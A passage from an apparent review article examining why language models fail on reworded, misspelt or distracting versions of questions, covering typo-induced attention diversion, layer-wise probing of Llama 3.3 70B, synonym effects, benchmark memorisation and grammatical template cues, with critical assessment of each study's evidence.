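*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* explains more specifically why typing errors hurt. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling can break it into several unusual pieces. The paper found that these pieces draw a disproportionate share of attention, an effect it calls attention diversion. When one word in ten was misspelt, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent for slips onto a neighbouring key and to 56.9 percent for swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" left accuracy at 84.0 percent, so extra length did not cause the drop.

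However, the amount of diverted attention does not predict the damage. Llama 3.1 8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, yet it lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K. Which word contained the error mattered more. When characters were swapped in a number, 77 percent of the correct answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when they were swapped only in other words.

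Many of the failures on numbers are probably not reasoning errors. Swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, and a model that correctly solves the problem with 61 gets marked wrong. According to the paper, nobody can recover the original number from such an edit, so the edit does not preserve the answer. The 33 percent and the losses on tasks that involve little arithmetic are better evidence of a real weakness. Keyboard slips, for example, lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 84.3 to 67.3 percent.

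The researchers also tried to undo the damage inside the models. When they restored the attention pattern from the clean question but left the misspelt tokens in place, three of the four models did significantly worse. Restoring both attention and token content recovered between 45 and 71 percent of the loss in three models. These results suggest that the damage to attention and the damage to token content depend on each other. In a further test, the researchers put back the exact original tokens, which restored accuracy completely. This amounts to asking the original question again, so accuracy would return whatever had caused the failure, and the result does not support the paper's inference that the models' reasoning was intact.

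The study could not examine the internals of GPT-5.4, which lost more accuracy from misspellings when extended reasoning was on. The table shows the loss on each benchmark in percentage points, based on 100 questions per benchmark. A minus sign means accuracy rose. HellaSwag questions are about how a passage continues.

| Benchmark | Keyboard slips, reasoning off | Keyboard slips, reasoning on | Swapped letters, reasoning off | Swapped letters, reasoning on |
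|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

HellaSwag accounts for most of the difference between reasoning on and off in the keyboard results. Without it, the average losses would be 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with it on, a gap that chance could easily produce. No one has observed longer reasoning building on a misread word in this model, which is the paper's explanation for the difference.

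### How an irrelevant sentence spoils the plan

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, followed Llama 3.3 70B through its 80 layers as it solved school word problems. They trained simple programs, called probes, to detect particular kinds of information in the hidden state just before the answer. The pencil problem can illustrate their account. By layer 22, the state no longer carries story words such as "Maya" or "pencils" in a form a probe can read. By layer 36, the plan, "multiply, then subtract", is fixed. The numbers 3, 12 and 7 appear at layer 40, and the answer, 29, appears by the last layer.

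The evidence for the first step is that the accuracy of probes for story words fell from 78 percent to 53 percent, about the level of guessing. No probe could detect the plan directly, because the same plan can take many forms. Qu and Gomes instead patched hidden states between pairs of problems that differed by one operation, and found that the effect of patching changed sharply between layers 22 and 36.

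They then added sentences that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In 346 cases, the model had failed with the distracting sentence but succeeded with a neutral one containing the same numbers. Copying the question's hidden states from the successful run fully restored the correct answer up to layer 22. By layer 36 the effect had fallen to 10 percent, so the model had evidently already formed the wrong plan.

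Switching off 297 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) in these layers reduced accuracy on previously solved problems from 100 to 2 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 98 percent. The random heads came from other layers, so the comparison does not show whether the chosen heads matter more than other heads in the same layers. Two annotators who didn't know which heads were off classified a sample of the errors, and attributed 91 percent to wrong or missing operations when the chosen heads were off, compared with 10 percent when the random heads were off.

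Doubling the output of 134 heads that resisted the distraction fixed 51 percent of the failures, while doubling the output of random heads fixed 19 percent. A crude disturbance can therefore correct some wrong answers, and this could explain some of the repairs in *Fragile Reasoning*.

The experiment tested added text, not paraphrase or schema changes, and it used distracting sentences chosen to be plausible. It is still the clearest internal evidence of a model building the wrong solution from a misleading feature of the question.

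### Lost links between question and answer

If rewording does damage by replacing the words that connect a question to its answer, synonyms should do more damage than grammatical changes that keep the same words. Replacing technical names should do the most damage, and supplying the missing connection should repair it.

Several results fit this explanation. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered MMLU scores far more than changes of grammar did. An older study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), compared the probabilities that models assigned to different versions of a sentence. The correlation was 0.79 to 0.93 between active and passive versions, but only 0.27 to 0.56 between sentences with similar meanings and different words. This is weaker evidence, because a rarer word makes a sentence less probable even for a reader who understands it perfectly. Among schema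 changes, opaque column names did little harm once a model could look up what they stood for.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked MedGemma-4B yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For one image, it answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but "no" to the paraphrase "Is pleural fluid present?" They split the model's hidden state into separate features, each of which ideally tracks one thing, and found that one feature went from 0 for the first question to 268 for the second. Removing that difference turned the answer back to "yes", though it undid only 28 percent of the shift in the model's preference. Removing a random feature undid 8 percent on average.

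Sadanandan and Behzadan think the feature distinguishes questions about whether a condition is present from questions about ruling it out. Their example does not fit this explanation, because both questions ask about presence and the feature was inactive for one of them. The change from "effusion" to "fluid" may matter more. The two questions are also not perfectly equivalent, because "effusion" is the clinical term for an abnormal build-up, whereas a small amount of pleural fluid is normal.

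Lost links cannot explain all the failures. "5 dollars" names the same amount as "$5", and quotation marks around a question replace no words, yet both edits reportedly caused many failures. Contraposition also keeps almost every content word. The explanation works best for technical terms and column names, where replacing a word can remove information.

### A broken match with memorised text

If a model has memorised a test question, even a slight change in wording should make it do worse, and its answers should change mostly from right to wrong. Rewording should not lower its accuracy on new questions.

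*Hubble* (2025) tested the first part by planting benchmark questions in the training data of several models. A single copy of a question raised accuracy on some benchmarks, but the benefit usually did not carry over to new wording. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the standard versions. On WinoGrande, a test of which word a blank stands for, models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Memorising a question can therefore make a changed version harder, as well as inflating the score on the original.

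This makes memorisation a credible cause of losses on old public benchmarks, including the ones in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*. But other results need a different explanation. *State of What Art?* (2024) used instructions that people had reworded after the models' training, so no model could have memorised the new wordings. The models were still about as inconsistent as they had been on earlier, machine-written paraphrases. Memorisation also doesn't explain the right answers that GPT-4.1 gained on reworded school problems.

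Memorised queries are also unlikely to explain why answers differed between database layouts in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, because the researchers created the databases themselves. Memorisation probably adds to the damage on well-known tests without being the main reason that answers change.

### Harder reading and extra steps

Some rewrites simply make a question harder. Errors should then increase with the difficulty of the sentence or the number of steps, more time to reason should help, and people should find the same versions difficult.

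The best support comes from contraposed rules, which GPT-5.4-mini handled better with extended reasoning, and from split tables. Models also solved mathematics problems more easily when the information came in the order in which they needed it, as Zhou, Zou and colleagues found in *The Curse of Verbalization* (2026). They first noticed the effect in unusual programming languages, where models struggled if a program ran in a different order from how it was written.

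The evidence from *Syntactic Blind Spots* is weaker. Failed questions had higher complexity scores than solved ones for all five models on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of word problems. On MultiArith, whose sentences are simpler and more uniform, failed questions had lower scores for three of the five models. Models answered some of the failed questions correctly after they were reworded more simply, but ordinary paraphrases fixed a similar share. A person checked only ten of the simpler versions. All ten preserved the meaning, but the model had answered all of them correctly, so the check is little evidence of the quality of the rest.

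Greater difficulty explains many failures after tables are reorganised, and some after logic is restated, without assuming that models rely on surface cues. It does not explain why replacing words did more damage than rearranging sentences. It also does not fit the damage from typing errors, which longer reasoning did not overcome, or the near-perfect consistency of people on *InvariantBench*.

### The wrong solution template

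A model may also mistake one kind of problem for another and apply the wrong method. This explanation makes the most specific prediction, which is that the wrong answer should be the one the mistaken method would give. *Syntactic Blind Spots* proposes such a mismatch but examines only final answers, and does not check whether the wrong ones match what another template would produce.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one grammatical pattern for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They then changed the wording in ways that either kept or destroyed the meaning. In their example, "Where is Paris located?" becomes either "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", which means the same, or "Where is Paris undefined?", which keeps the grammar but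 makes no sense.

| Wording of the test | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 94% |
| Same grammar, synonyms | 91% | 93% |
| Same grammar, opposite words | 90% | 93% |
| New grammar, same meaning | 53% | 84% |
| Same grammar, random words | 24% | 13% |
| Grammar from another type of fact | 42% | 40% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the trained answer. The smaller model did so far more often when the sentence had lost its meaning than when a paraphrase had kept the meaning intact. Putting a fact in the grammar of another type also more than halved the number of right answers. These results are strong evidence that the models had learned to rely on grammar as a cue, though not on grammar alone, because random words in the same pattern produced few of the trained answers.

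In the training data, grammar perfectly predicted the type of fact, which it never does in ordinary text. Results were mixed in models without this training. OLMo-2 7B's score for judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85 to 48 percent when the instruction followed a pattern from another domain. Llama 4 Maverick's scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another changed by no more than four points.

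In database tasks, Code Llama's habit of joining every table, which it learned in training, fits the template explanation well. Qu and Gomes found a similar error, in which models put a distracting number into the plan. But templates do not easily explain answers that change from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong, and most paraphrase studies never checked whether the errors followed a cue.

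### Whether this amounts to surface-level processing

The evidence doesn't support the claim that models process only the surface of a question. A system that only matched wording should fail on most new wordings, but strong models usually keep their answers. Inside Llama 3.3 70B, the names and objects of a story also stop being readable before the model settles on a plan, which would be strange if it were matching the story's words to a stored answer. The model could still have used a misleading cue earlier.

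Some internal findings seem to support the opposite conclusion, but they are weak evidence. Zhang and Guo found that the written reasoning for original and reworded versions diverged from the second step, and *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* found that hidden states cluster by format. A model could show either pattern and still reach the same answer by equivalent steps.

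The evidence that models rely partly on surface cues is much stronger. When Shaib and colleagues changed the meaning but kept a cue, the models' answers followed the cue. Even so, a failure on an ordinary benchmark rarely shows that surface cues were the cause. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most tests mix the operation of interest with background knowledge, several steps of reasoning, and the handling of ambiguity or distractions. A wrong answer may come from any of these.

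The internal evidence also comes almost entirely from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, several of them from 2024 or earlier. Outside researchers normally cannot run these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the weights are not public. The case that those models rely on surface cues still depends on which wrong answers they give.
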